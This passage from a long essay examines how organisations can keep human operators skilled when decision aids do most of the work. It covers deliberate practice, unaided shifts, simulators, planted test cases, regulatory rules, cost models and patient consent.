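A crash in a simulator hurts nobody, so a learner who only wants faster laps might do better to practise there without help. The algorithm is more promising for practice on real work, where mistakes can hurt people. An aid for doctors could give full answers on scans that a particular doctor nearly always reads correctly and on scans that are far too hard for them, and give only hints on the rest. This would require records of how the doctor does with and without help. It also relies on the assumption that people learn most where help improves their results most, which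 is reasonable but not always true.

### What the more demanding designs cost

Designs that leave more thinking to the operator can take longer. The Turkish pupils spent 13% more time with GPT Tutor than with GPT Base, and Fogliato and colleagues cite earlier work in which making people think before they saw advice slowed them down. In their own study, they found no sign of a delay. Radiologists who decided first took a median of 139 seconds per X-ray, compared with 152 for the others. But some radiologists took six times as long as others, so the study could have missed a moderate delay. When a patient is deteriorating, a doctor needs the full answer at once and can study the explanation later.

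People also tend to dislike the extra effort. The radiologists who decided first rated the AI as less useful and felt it helped their speed and confidence less. In Buçinca's experiments on making people think before they take advice, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. An employer who chooses an aid by user satisfaction will probably choose one that gives complete answers. Users can also get around such designs. At the Turkish school, staff watched the classroom to stop pupils opening other websites, but a student at home can switch off a chatbot's study mode.

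Leaving part of a task to people does the most harm when they can't do that part. In the thunderstorm case, one of the pilots who could only sketch flew all the way around the weather and used 24% more fuel than a sensible route needed. A hint to compare two scans doesn't help a trainee who doesn't know what growth in a nodule means, and the patient may be harmed as a result.

GPT Tutor dealt with this by giving more information to pupils who were still stuck. A decision aid could do the same for a trainee by first pointing to the older scan, then explaining what growth suggests, and finally giving the diagnosis. GPT Tutor withheld the final answer, but a decision aid should not, because the patient needs a correct decision today, even if some trainees will click straight through to the diagnosis.

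## Practising decisions without the aid

A trainee who relies on an aid's diagnosis may get the patient the right treatment but still needs to learn to diagnose. Experienced operators also need practice to keep their skill once an aid handles most of their cases. Both can practise making decisions without the aid, in real work or in simulation. An employer can arrange this by switching the aid off now and then, but how much people learn depends on which cases they get and whether they find out how well they did.

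### What makes practice deliberate

Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer (1993) argued in *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* that experience alone does not make people experts. They called practice designed to improve a particular skill "deliberate practice", and drew its conditions from earlier research on learning. Learners have to be trying to improve, and the task has to suit what they already know. They also need immediate feedback that shows what went wrong, and repeated practice on the same or similar tasks. Ideally, a teacher chooses tasks that target the learner's weaknesses and decides when to make the tasks harder.

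Suppose a doctor tends to miss small growths near the edge of the lung. A teacher could pick 30 old scans, half of them with such a growth, and ask the doctor to mark anything suspicious. After each scan, the doctor learns whether there was a growth and where. Once the doctor finds nearly all the growths, the teacher moves on to scans with fainter ones.

Ordinary work rarely gives people many attempts at the same task. A baseball batter may get only 5 to 15 pitches in a three-hour game, one or two of which test a particular weakness, but can face several hundred in three hours of practice with a dedicated pitcher. Mistakes at work also have serious consequences, so people stick to methods they trust and can stay well below their potential for years. Ericsson and colleagues cite a study of typesetters with about ten years' experience, whose performance improved by 58% to 97% over 20 weeks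 after they were offered a bonus for improving.

Deliberate practice is tiring, and Ericsson and colleagues thought it isn't enjoyable in itself, so people do it for the results. They also observed that people rarely start it spontaneously. An employer who makes practice optional should therefore expect most operators to do very little.

### The dispute over how much practice explains

The 1993 paper made a stronger claim, that differences between performers, even elite ones, depend largely on how much deliberate practice they have done. Part of the evidence came from violin students, whose estimates of their past practice matched their level of skill. Macnamara and Maitra (2019) repeated the violin study in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, with safeguards to keep the researchers' expectations from influencing the results, and did not reproduce its core finding.

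An earlier meta-analysis found that deliberate practice accounted for only 14% of the variation in performance between people, including 26% for games and less than 1% for professions. In *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, Ericsson and Harwell (2019) replied that deliberate practice originally meant practice guided by a teacher, and that the meta-analysis had used a different definition. *Reproducibility in Psychological Science* adds that the "professionals" in the meta-analysis included insurance sales agents and football referees. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, which compares several meta-analyses, concludes that practice is important but usually explains less than half of the variation.

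This dispute matters less to a designer than it seems to. The 14% is the share of the differences in performance between people that practice explains, not the share of anyone's skill that comes from practice. If everyone on a team practised the same number of hours, practice would explain none of the differences between them, even if they would all be hopeless without it. An employer needs to know how well the same people would perform with and without practice, which takes an experiment. The low figure for professions is still a reason for caution, because much of the best evidence for deliberate practice comes from music, chess and sport, where good training methods are well established.

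### Why switching the aid off is not enough

An operator who works a morning without the aid has to make the decisions, but may not get any feedback on them. A doctor who misses a growth, for example, usually doesn't find out. Ericsson and colleagues warn that without adequate feedback, even highly motivated people improve very little. The operator also gets whatever cases come in that morning, most of which may be easy.

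One partial solution is to run the aid in the background and show its answer after the operator has decided. The patient still benefits from the aid, and the operator gets feedback within seconds. But the aid's answer may be wrong, and the radiologists in Fogliato's experiment who decided first mostly ignored the AI when its answer differed from theirs. The practice is probably more useful if operators have to explain each disagreement and later see what the patient actually had.

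Practising on known faults has a different weakness. Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, and that engineers may not know how the plant would behave even in a fault they can predict. She added that learning to recognise faults doesn't teach people how to deal with unfamiliar ones or choose the right response. She found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide the intelligence.

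Bainbridge's alternative was to teach general strategies. A plant controller who sees a strange pair of readings could check whether other sensors agree, keep the process stable, work out which parts of the plant could affect both readings, and then change one thing at a time. Trainees can practise these strategies on faults that are new to them but that their trainers understand. Drills on known faults are still useful where a fast, practised response can give the controller more time, but she thought they had to cover every category of failure.

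### Unaided work at set times

Bainbridge's simplest proposal was to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. She added that "if this suggestion is laughable then simulator practice must be provided." The equivalent for a decision aid is to hide its advice for the first half-hour of the day, or on a few cases that the software picks at random. Operators probably shouldn't choose the cases themselves, because they would be tempted to keep the aid for the difficult ones.

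The best-known evidence comes from *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996). The experiment used the same kind of flight simulation as the 1993 experiment on complacency, in which people had to catch engine faults that an automatic system missed. Midway through the second of three half-hour sessions, one group took over the engine monitoring for ten minutes. A second group did so only if they had been catching too few faults, and a control group never did.

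A US Navy collection edited by Morrison (1993), *The Adaptive Function allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program*, reports figures from what appears to be the same experiment, with 18 people who were not pilots. During the first 40 minutes, all three groups caught about 35% of the faults that the automatic system missed. After the ten minutes of manual work, the first two groups caught about 62%. Experienced pilots also improved after a manual period, though they caught more faults to begin with. The benefit faded over the rest of the experiment, but in a follow-up, a second manual period helped to keep the detection rate up.

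Later experiments found less benefit from returning tasks to people. Jones (2007), in *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, gave students repeated five-minute manual periods. The students caught more faults during those periods but no more afterwards. In *Effects Of Display And Task Features On System Monitoring Performance*, Stader, Leavens and colleagues (2013) returned the monitoring task to people halfway through an experiment with 60 participants and found no significant effect. Mouloua supervised Jones and co-wrote the 2013 paper, so unfamiliarity with the original method probably doesn't explain these results. Jones's five-minute periods may have been too short, but that doesn't obviously explain the 2013 result.

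Very frequent switching may also do harm. In another experiment in Morrison's collection, either people turned on automatic steering for two minutes at a time or the computer did it for them. Preliminary results suggested that performance got worse as the number of switches increased, although automation seemed to harm performance less when people controlled the switching themselves. One longer unaided period is therefore probably better than many short ones.

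Even the positive results probably reflect attention rather than recovered skill. Ten minutes is too short to recover a lost skill, and the task only required people to notice faults, not diagnose them or choose a response. The experiments provide some support for using unaided periods to help people catch an aid's errors, but they don't show that these periods keep people able to decide alone. The argument that they do rests on general evidence that people lose skills they don't use. If the aid did cause the fall in the Polish colonoscopy study, unaided work alone may not be enough to preserve skill.

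### Simulators and refresher training

A simulator lets operators practise for events they might meet once in a career, without anyone getting hurt if they respond badly. Bainbridge thought that a very primitive simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process. Still pictures are enough for faults that an operator can recognise from a steady pattern on the control panel. Faults that appear as changes over time need a simulator that shows those changes, and only a very realistic one can teach fast, accurate reactions. Practising without a decision aid is often easier than practising without an automatic controller. A radiologist can practise on a folder of old scans, because reading an old scan is almost the same task as reading a new one.

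Refresher training aims to restore a skill to the level someone reached at the end of their original training. Sullivan, Elshenawy and colleagues (2019), in *Acquiring and Maintaining Technical Skills Using Simulation*, distinguish it from initial, maintenance and booster training, partly by how competent the learner still is when the training starts.

Frank and Kluge (2018) compared three kinds of refresher in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, which reports experiments with 240 engineering students. In the first week, the students learned to start up a simulated waste-water plant. The basic procedure had 13 steps, such as opening a valve to a certain flow rate and waiting for a tank to fill. A week later, the students had one of four experiences:

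- The practice group started the plant four times and could use the manual.
- The test group had a single attempt without help, after reading that a small town's water supply depended on it.
- The rehearsal group did written exercises, such as putting the steps in order and finding errors in a faulty sequence.
- The control group had no refresher.

In the third week, everyone started the plant again without help. Each experiment used a different version of the task, and the table gives the mistakes that students made as a share of all possible mistakes:

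| Refresher | Fixed procedure | Procedure that depends on a reading | Two procedures at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 26% | 35% | 35% |
| Test | 39% | 60% | 48% |
| Written rehearsal | 42% | 60% | 43% |
| None | 53% | 67% | 64% |

The practice group did best in all three experiments, but it did significantly better than the test group only on the procedure that depended on a reading. The practice group also had four attempts and a manual, while the test group had one attempt, so the advantage may come from the amount of practice. Frank and Kluge had chosen the test partly because memory research suggests that retrieving something unaided strengthens the memory more than studying it again, but they did not find this benefit.

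Of the three procedures, the one that depended on a reading is the closest to making a decision, and students forgot it badly. The practice group's average output of purified gas fell from 378 litres in the first week to 106 in the third, and the control group's fell from 396 to 19. The students were novices with two hours of training, so experienced operators should retain much more. All three procedures had a correct sequence that students could memorise, so the experiments provide little evidence about how to prepare people for faults that no procedure covers.

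The best kind of refresher probably depends on the person. According to a 2022 review of research on high-risk industries, people with less experience benefit more from practising a task than from rehearsing it mentally. Marina Klostermann, who led the review, told Ruhr University Bochum (2022) that even minor interventions, such as watching a video of the task, can help.

In medicine, researchers disagree about how long skills learned in simulators last. *Simulation-based procedure training (SBPT) in rarely performed procedures* describes studies in which skills lasted 14 months and others in which they had declined by six months. In *Long-term retention assessment after simulation-based-training of pediatric procedural skills*, emergency doctors who had trained six months earlier performed rare procedures on children 15% worse than doctors who had just trained. Those who had trained four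 years earlier did no better than doctors with no training. *Procedural Skills Decay in Emergency Medicine*, a 2026 review, found few studies designed mainly to measure skill decay and little data on senior doctors.

For takeover, the most useful simulation is probably one in which the aid fails partway through:

1. The operator works through realistic cases with the aid.
2. The instructor makes the aid fail without warning, either by shutting it down or by giving it a case it can't handle.
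3. The operator works out what is going on, decides what to do and acts, with a realistic time limit.
4. The instructor and operator go through what the operator noticed, when they noticed it and what they could have checked sooner.

Simulator practice makes the operator build up a picture of the situation quickly after the aid has been handling much of the work, which a quiet morning without the aid doesn't require. Its main weakness is that people in a simulator expect something to go wrong, so an operator who copes well there may be slower during routine work.

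### Decision exercises with expert comparison

Much of an expert's skill lies in knowing what to look at and what to worry about, which a right-or-wrong score doesn't measure. Gary Klein, a psychologist known for studying how firefighters make decisions, developed ShadowBox to address this. The training method, which builds on work by New York firefighter Neil Hintze, lets people compare their thinking with that of experts without the experts having to be present.

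Trainees read a realistic scenario that stops at several decision points. At each one, they rank a few options (actions, goals or pieces of information to look for) and write down their reasons. They then see how a panel of experts ranked the same options and why, and write down what the experts noticed that they had missed.

For the doctor with the lung scan, a decision point might offer four next steps: compare the scan with an older one, arrange a biopsy, repeat the scan in three months, or ask about past infections. If the doctor ranks the biopsy first and the panel ranks the comparison first, the panel's reasons are more useful than its ranking. The panel might explain that a nodule that hasn't changed in two years is much less likely to be cancer, so checking the older scan could spare the patient a biopsy.

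Klein and Joseph Borders tested the method with US Marines and soldiers and reported in 2016 that a few hours of training brought people's rankings closer to the experts'. That is encouraging, but the test used the same kind of ranking as the training, so it doesn't show whether people make better decisions at work. Experts can also all make the same mistake. A hospital could reduce that risk by using old cases with known outcomes, so that trainees see both what the panel thought and what turned out to be true.

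The written scenario also makes the exercise easier than real work, because it mentions the older scan, which a doctor at work would have to think of looking for. Designers can make the exercise harder by asking trainees to write their own options before they see the list. Even then, trainees have plenty of time to think, so the exercise trains judgement much better than speed. It suits decision aids well because trainees practise the recalling, weighing and choosing that an aid tends to take over, and it needs only a document and an hour.

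### Planted test cases

Airports train and test baggage screeners on the job with software called threat image projection, which inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The software records whether the screener reports the threat and displays a message explaining that it was artificial or pointing out the miss. Under European Union rules, this counts as a form of recurrent training if the library of threat images is large enough.

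Planting threats makes sense because people are bad at finding things they rarely see. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered pictures for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Wolfe's team later found that people could still see the rare targets about as well but had become readier to answer "no". Several remedies failed, but a short burst of practice with many targets and full feedback helped people keep up a better standard during a later period with few targets and no feedback.

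With a decision aid, the employer plants mistakes by the aid. The employer takes an old case with a known answer, attaches wrong advice of a kind the aid really gives, and mixes the case into the day's work. To test whether operators miss problems when the aid gives no warning, the employer uses a case with a known problem and suppresses the warning. As soon as the operator decides, the system reveals that the case was a test and shows the evidence against the advice. It also discards the decision so nobody acts on it.

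Planted cases also make checking much easier to measure. In the earlier example, only four of an operator's 800 cases a month came with wrong advice, too few to tell good checking from bad. If the employer plants another 16 cases with wrong advice, one month is enough to tell them apart fairly reliably. An operator who normally catches 40% of errors has about a 6% chance of catching ten or more of the 16, while one who normally catches 80% has about a 3% chance of catching nine or fewer.

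However, Bainbridge warned against artificially raising the rate of computer failures to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. In the example, the 16 planted errors raise the apparent error rate from one in 200 to about one in 41. Bainbridge also described a study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. Baggage screening mostly avoids this loss of trust, since a planted gun doesn't make the X-ray machine look unreliable. Telling operators immediately that an error was planted should help them discount it, though perhaps not completely.

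No experiment described so far has tested planted errors in an aid's advice over months of real work. The best indirect support comes from Manzey's students, who were less likely to follow wrong advice if they had already seen the aid fail once. Planted errors cover only the kinds of mistake somebody thought to plant, and operators may learn to recognise them by small clues, such as an old date. If managers use the results to punish people, operators will have a strong incentive to look for those clues instead of checking the advice.

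### What aviation, nuclear power and medicine require

Airline pilots must follow firm rules on recent experience, but guidance on flying by hand is mostly advisory. US rules require an airline pilot to have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, and pilots regularly return to the simulator for training and checks. In a 2013 safety alert, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly manually when workload is low. Its 2022 guidance on flight path management also supports manual flying, but airlines don't have to follow it. The FAA design standard recommends that company policies guide people on when to use automation but leave the final choice to the user.

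European regulators had similar concerns. In 2012, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, Michel Masson of the European Aviation Safety Agency described a review of more than 100 problems in how crews interacted with automation. The reviewers gave top priority to 12, including the decline of manual and cognitive flying skills from lack of practice. They proposed revising the requirements for manual flying and for recurrent training in managing automation.

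Manual flying doesn't necessarily exercise a pilot's judgement. Modern aircraft have a flight director, which displays the pitch and bank needed to follow the planned path. A pilot who follows it by hand practises control, but the computer still works out what to do. Casner's study suggested that thinking skills fade faster than hand skills, so airlines also need exercises in which pilots diagnose a problem and choose where to go.

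Nuclear power has stricter rules. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long required licensed control-room operators to requalify continuously, in cycles of no more than two years, with a written examination and an annual operating test. To keep a licence active, an operator has also had to work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. Shifts keep operators familiar with the plant as it is now, but almost nothing goes wrong on most of them, so operators practise for accidents in a simulator.

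Medicine has advice on practising for rare emergencies. In its 2020 resuscitation guidelines, the American Heart Association backed deliberate practice and mastery learning, in which people keep practising until they meet a set standard, after evidence that courses based on these methods led to less skill decay. Doctors who use AI do not appear to have an equivalent of the pilots' 90-day rule. Van de Sande and colleagues made institutions responsible for preserving such skills, but left each hospital to decide what sessions without AI should involve.

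### A sample month for one team

Unaided work, simulators and decision exercises mainly prepare operators to take over from the aid, because they have to reach a decision alone. Planted cases mainly train operators to catch errors, because they have to find what is wrong with advice already on the screen. An operator who gets good at this may still be unable to reach the right answer without advice. The two skills overlap, though, since people who can't diagnose a case themselves will struggle to judge someone else's diagnosis.

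The schedule and amounts below are examples for a team of doctors who each read about 40 scans a day with an aid. No study has tested this combination.

| When | What each doctor does | What it mainly trains |
|---|---|---|
| Every Monday | Reads the first ten scans without advice, then sees the aid's answer after each decision and explains any disagreement | Takeover |
| First Wednesday, 30 minutes | Reads old scans chosen to target a personal weakness, with the confirmed diagnosis after each one | Takeover |
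| Second Wednesday, 45 minutes | Works through two past cases, ranks the options and compares the reasons with those of three senior colleagues | Takeover |
| Third Wednesday, one hour | Reads a simulated list of urgent scans, during which the aid fails without warning | Takeover |
| Spread over the month | Meets 16 planted cases, half with wrong advice and half with a missing warning | Catching errors |
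| Last Friday, 30 minutes | Reviews the month's mistakes with a colleague and picks a weakness to work on next | Both |

The doctors know that the schedule includes planted cases, but not when they will appear. On Mondays, the aid still warns them immediately if it detects something that can't wait. A control-room team would replace the ten unaided scans with a period of manual control, if the plant allows it. The team would also spend more of the month in the simulator, because its real shifts include far fewer difficult decisions.

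## How much practice is worth its cost

The sample month takes each doctor nearly three hours away from patients. Each doctor also reads ten of the week's 200 scans, or 5%, before seeing any advice. Whether this is worthwhile depends on four claims:

1. The aid will sometimes fail, be absent or not fit the case.
2. When that happens, a person can do better than a safe shutdown, a delay or a second machine.
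3. Practice keeps the person able to do so.
4. The benefit is greater than the cost.

If any of them is false, an employer has little reason to pay for practice in takeover.

### When a person is the best backup

An employer can safely assume that an aid will sometimes fail, but it is harder to estimate how often. Outages are easy to count, but a case the aid can't handle may at first look like any other, and work tends to continue despite the failure. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, give the example of a program that still compiles even though the tool meant to check its code has failed to analyse it.

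Bainbridge accepted that a person is not the best backup when a shutdown is cheap or a failure is very fast. She thought an operator could shut down a plant by hand if the plant could be left for several minutes while the operator worked out what was happening. If there isn't time to take every action by hand, she wanted some of them automated and the rest left to a highly practised operator.

When a decision aid fails, its users can often wait until it is working again. A hospital whose aid is down on Tuesday can postpone its routine scans until Wednesday, so its staff need only enough unaided skill to handle the urgent ones.

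A second machine may also do better than a person. *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, an analysis in NASA's archive, compares the expected costs of their missed faults and false alarms. Suppose that ten of every 1,000 readings indicate a real fault. A person misses two of the ten and raises 50 false alarms, while a machine misses one and raises 100. If a missed fault is as bad as 20 false alarms, the person is the better choice, with errors equivalent to 90 false alarms against the machine's 120. If it is as bad as 100 false alarms, the machine is better (200 against 250), although it makes nearly twice as many errors.

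Designers should test people and current AI systems on the failures that matter, rather than assume that people will do better. The usual reason for preferring a person is that people cope better with unfamiliar situations. Margondai and colleagues list this among the lasting human advantages, along with reliability over long tasks and knowing when one might be wrong. But much of their evidence comes from tests of AI systems released between 2023 and 2025, and they acknowledge that the gap has been shrinking.

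### A simple model

Suppose an operator decides a share r of cases unaided and gets a share u of them wrong. On the remaining cases, the error rate is a when the aid works and m when it fails, which it does in a share f of cases. The overall error rate is then:

r × u + (1 − r) × [(1 − f) × a + f × m]

Practice lowers u and m, so raising r has a benefit as well as a drawback. An example with invented numbers shows how they compare. The aid fails in 1% of cases, and the operator decides 5% of cases unaided. The error rate is 2% with a working aid and 8% without one. When the aid fails, an operator who has practised gets 20% of cases wrong, and one who hasn't gets 50% wrong.

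Practice loses about 5% × 6 = 0.30 percentage points and gains 95% × 1% × 30 = 0.285 points, so the two nearly cancel out. The table shows the same result for 10,000 cases, about a year's work for one of the doctors. It also includes a third option, in which the operator gets the same benefit from a simulator and uses the aid on every real case.

| | No practice | 5% of real cases unaided | Simulator practice |
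|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on unaided cases | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Errors while the aid works | 198 | 188 | 198 |
| Errors when the aid fails | 50 | 19 | 20 |
| Total errors | 248 | 247 | 218 |
| Total if errors when the aid fails count tenfold | 698 | 418 | 398 |

(Practice on real cases comes out one error ahead because an aid can't fail on a case where nobody is using it.)

If errors made while the aid is unavailable count ten times as much as other errors, practice cuts total harm by 40%. That weighting is reasonable for a pilot whose automation fails in a storm, because mistakes are most dangerous then. It is harder to justify for a radiology department, where a growth missed during an outage on an ordinary day does the same harm as one missed at any other time.

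Simulator practice avoids 30 errors a year without exposing any patient to an unaided decision. If it takes an hour a week, each avoided error requires about 100 minutes of practice. If only half of the benefit carries over to real work, that rises to more than three hours, which may still be a good use of a doctor's time. Employers should therefore use simulators and old cases first, and have doctors practise on real cases only for skills that these methods can't maintain.

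The model may also undervalue practice, because it assumes that practice has no effect on a. If practice helped operators catch slightly more of the aid's mistakes, and so lowered the error rate with a working aid from 2% to 1.7%, that alone would prevent about 28 errors. The whole improvement in takeover prevents about the same number, because the aid works far more often than it fails.

### How much skill 5% of cases preserves

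The model's most doubtful assumption is that so little practice makes so much difference. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) assumes instead that skill eventually settles in proportion to the share of work done without AI, so an analyst who uses AI for half of the work ends up with half of their potential skill. On that assumption, an operator at r = 5% would keep only 5% of their potential skill. If m falls in proportion to the skill kept, it would drop by 1.5 percentage points instead of 30, and practising on real cases would increase total errors from 248 to 274.

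Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, derive a more flexible formula. In terms of r, long-run skill as a share of the maximum is:

r ÷ [r + d × (1 − r)]

Here d measures how strongly handing over a case erodes skill, compared with how strongly practising one builds it. The result at r = 5% depends almost entirely on d:

| Value of d | Long-run skill at r = 5% |
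|---|---|
| 2 (Huang and Vishnoi's main illustration) | 3% |
| 1 (matches Caosun and Aral) | 5% |
| 0.1 | 34% |
| 0.01 | 84% |

In the invented example, d therefore has to be around 0.01, meaning that one practised case makes up for about a hundred cases handed to the aid. That may be realistic for a doctor with decades of experience who practises on well-chosen cases with feedback, but it seems very optimistic for a novice. Neither paper estimates d for experienced operators, so an employer would have to estimate it by retesting its own staff over time.

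Park, Kim and Han (2026) simulated compulsory practice in *The enrichment paradox*. People's capability settled at 16% of the maximum with no compulsory practice, 22% when they did a tenth of their tasks without AI, 31% at a fifth and 53% at two-fifths. Park and colleagues describe practice on a fifth of tasks as preserving 92% more capability. That is true compared with no compulsory practice, but people still lose more than two-thirds of their capability. The simulation's forgetting rates are also based partly on the Polish colonoscopy results and the Turkish school exam, neither of which clearly measured forgetting.

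In these simulations, each extra tenth of practice helps more than the one before. If that is right, a hospital with 20 doctors might do better if one doctor always worked unaided than if all 20 worked unaided on 5% of their cases. For the same number of unaided cases, one doctor would keep nearly full skill. That doctor could take the unusual cases that the aid can't handle, but could not cover for 19 colleagues during an outage. If the first few hours of practice help most, as seems plausible for experienced people, spreading practice across the team is better.

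Huang and Vishnoi also give a reason for fixing the amount of practice in advance. When people adjust how much they use AI based on how well it performs, small initial differences can leave one person with lasting high skill and another with lasting low skill. Someone who starts slightly less skilled sees the AI doing better, uses it more, practises less and falls further behind. A fixed share of unaided work prevents this.

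### What employers would choose

More reliable aids reduce the need for backup skill but can make it harder to keep. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, found that for a firm concerned only with having a backup, the future value of a worker's skill depends on how often the AI fails, not on how good it is when it works. In their model, however, workers also need occasional failures to learn from. To keep skill constant, the share of work that has to involve the person is:

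forgetting rate ÷ (learning rate × AI failure rate + forgetting rate)

As failures become rarer, this share approaches 100%. Bauer (2026) applied the formula in *The Institutional Window* and got 75% for software development, assuming that AI fails in 30% of cases, and 92% for radiology, assuming 10%. With similar learning and forgetting rates, a 1% failure rate would give about 99%. These figures depend on the assumption that people learn only from AI failures. A doctor can also learn from planned exercises with feedback, so the figures don't rule out practising on only 5% of cases.

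Gan and Gan's model most closely addresses how much practice to pay for. In it, an organisation uses people and an automatic checker to find errors, and chooses the practice and training that minimise its total costs, including the harm from missed errors. A better checker leaves fewer errors for people to find, so their skill is worth less while the checker works. The table shows what happens when the checker fails after working for a long time.

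| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the best checker is without it about a fifth of the time, but starts retraining as soon as the checker fails. This isn't careless, because over the long run the organisation misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest checker. All these figures come from simulations with chosen parameters, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't predict what a real organisation would do.

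An organisation that doesn't bear all the harm from its errors keeps less skill. In the model with the middle checker, an organisation that bears only 30% of the harm catches 23% of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50% if it bears all the harm. Caosun and Aral describe a similar problem, in which a manager who fully understands that workers will lose skill may still choose heavy AI use because the gains come before the losses. If the manager also cares less about the future than the worker does, the worker can end up worse off than if the firm had never adopted AI.

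As an alternative to minimising expected cost, Gan and Gan suggest setting a minimum standard, such as catching at least half of errors whenever the checker fails. In their simulations, this didn't raise expected cost with the two weaker checkers, but raised it by about 15% with the best one. The approach is practical because nobody has to estimate f, which is hard for rare failures.

A plan to retrain people after a failure does not meet such a standard, because training takes time. If people lose 10% of their skill each period and new training first helps after four periods, they have to start with 37% more skill than the minimum. Being more cautious during a failure can also help an organisation meet the standard. In simulations where the best checker was gone, accepting false alarms on 20% of sound cases instead of 5% raised the share of errors caught from 21.5% to 50.6%.

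A minimum standard works only if someone measures performance against it. In 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more, but government auditors found in 2016 that the agency was not in a good position to determine how often pilots did so.

### The case for full automation

Where an aid is far better than a person, unaided practice on real cases can do more harm than good. If the gap between u and a in the simple model were 20 percentage points instead of six, the 500 unaided cases would cause about 100 extra errors and avoid about 30 when the aid fails. If the gap stayed at six points but the aid were ten times more reliable, practice would cause 30 extra errors and avoid only about three. Both changes are likely as aids improve, so an amount of practice that is worthwhile today may not be in two years.

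Keeping a person involved can also make decisions worse while the aid is working. Singh and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues (2024) in which access to a language model did not improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone. They also cite a radiology study in which doctors gave too little weight to AI predictions. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) describes a fact-checking experiment in which AI alone did better than AI combined with people. Regular practice may make people more confident about overruling the aid, which helps only if they can tell when it is wrong.

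Motivating effort also gets more expensive as aids improve. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the final answer, the cost of keeping people trying rises without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. Suppose careful checking takes effort that a worker values at $1 a case, and catches half of the AI's errors. If the AI is wrong in one case in ten, checking raises the chance of a correct answer by five percentage points, so the worker needs a bonus of $20 per correct answer to make checking worthwhile. If the AI is wrong in one case in a thousand, the bonus has to be $2,000. An employer could avoid this by paying for errors caught in planted cases, where checking makes a difference much more often.

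Bainbridge expected people to stay involved partly because the public would not accept high-risk systems without them. That is no longer generally true. Waymo's cars carry passengers with no driver and, according to research that Singh and colleagues cite, crash less often than human drivers. A remote specialist can still advise a car when the road is ambiguous, but this is much less involvement than Bainbridge had in mind.

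### Why some human skill may still be worth keeping

A second machine is a good backup only if it doesn't fail at the same time as the main one. If two systems each fail in 1% of cases for unrelated reasons, both fail in one case in 10,000, and there is almost no reason to practise on real patients. If half of the failures affect both, one case in 200 still has no working aid. *An Economy of AI Agents* suggests that AI agents' errors may be more correlated than people's. Two aids may also depend on the same cloud provider or hospital network, so a single outage could disable both. But a doctor and an aid can also fail together, for example when both rely on a scan labelled with the wrong patient's name.

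Accountability is a common reason for keeping a person in charge. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that people can take moral responsibility and machines can't. They also argue that good judgement includes a sensitivity to situations that can't be reduced to rules, because otherwise designers would already have built it into the machines. This is unconvincing as a claim about performance, because current AI learns many things that nobody has written down as rules. The point about responsibility is stronger, but it doesn't show that a person has to make or approve every decision. A hospital's medical director could be responsible for choosing an aid, monitoring its results and withdrawing it if they get worse.

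If the law or an employer makes an operator responsible for each decision, they need enough skill to disagree with the aid. Otherwise, they take the blame for decisions they had no real ability to change. According to Gan and Gan, the European Union's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not specify how those people should stay competent once AI does the routine work.

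The best reason to keep skilled people, even with an excellent aid, is that someone has to judge the aid. To find out whether a new version is better than the old one, or whether accuracy has dropped because patients have changed, a hospital needs cases with reliable answers. Biopsies and later events provide some of these answers, but many decisions have no such test and need an expert who can reach an answer without the aid. This justifies keeping a group of experts in practice, but not regular unaided work for every operator.

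### Consent to unaided practice

In the simple model, practising on real cases causes about 30 extra errors among 500 patients and prevents nearly as many among other patients, who are treated when the aid fails. Most of the patients who bear the risk will never benefit from it, and they might reasonably object to a doctor deliberately working without the best available help.

Hospitals already ask patients to accept some risk when trainees treat them under supervision, because otherwise there would be no experienced doctors later. Asking patients to accept treatment without the aid is easiest to defend when everyone shares the risk. If software picks at random which cases doctors handle unaided, every patient has the same small chance of being one of them and the same small chance of needing a practised doctor when the aid fails. A patient who didn't know which would happen to them could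 sensibly agree, provided the total harm falls. This defence fails if the hospital practises mainly on patients who are poor or unlikely to complain.

Asking each patient is more respectful, but if most refuse, the patients left to practice on will be those who didn't understand the question. Airline passengers can't realistically refuse individually, so a regulator has to decide for them and should publish the rules.

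The consent a hospital needs from patients should depend on how much risk the practice adds. The added risk is small if the doctor decides first, the aid's answer arrives before anyone acts on the decision, and someone resolves each disagreement instead of just letting the doctor's first answer stand. A general notice to patients is then probably enough. If the aid is known to be much better than the doctor, the hospital should establish that old cases or a simulator can't provide the same practice, and then ask the patient before withholding the aid's answer altogether.

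## How AI assistants treat their users' skills

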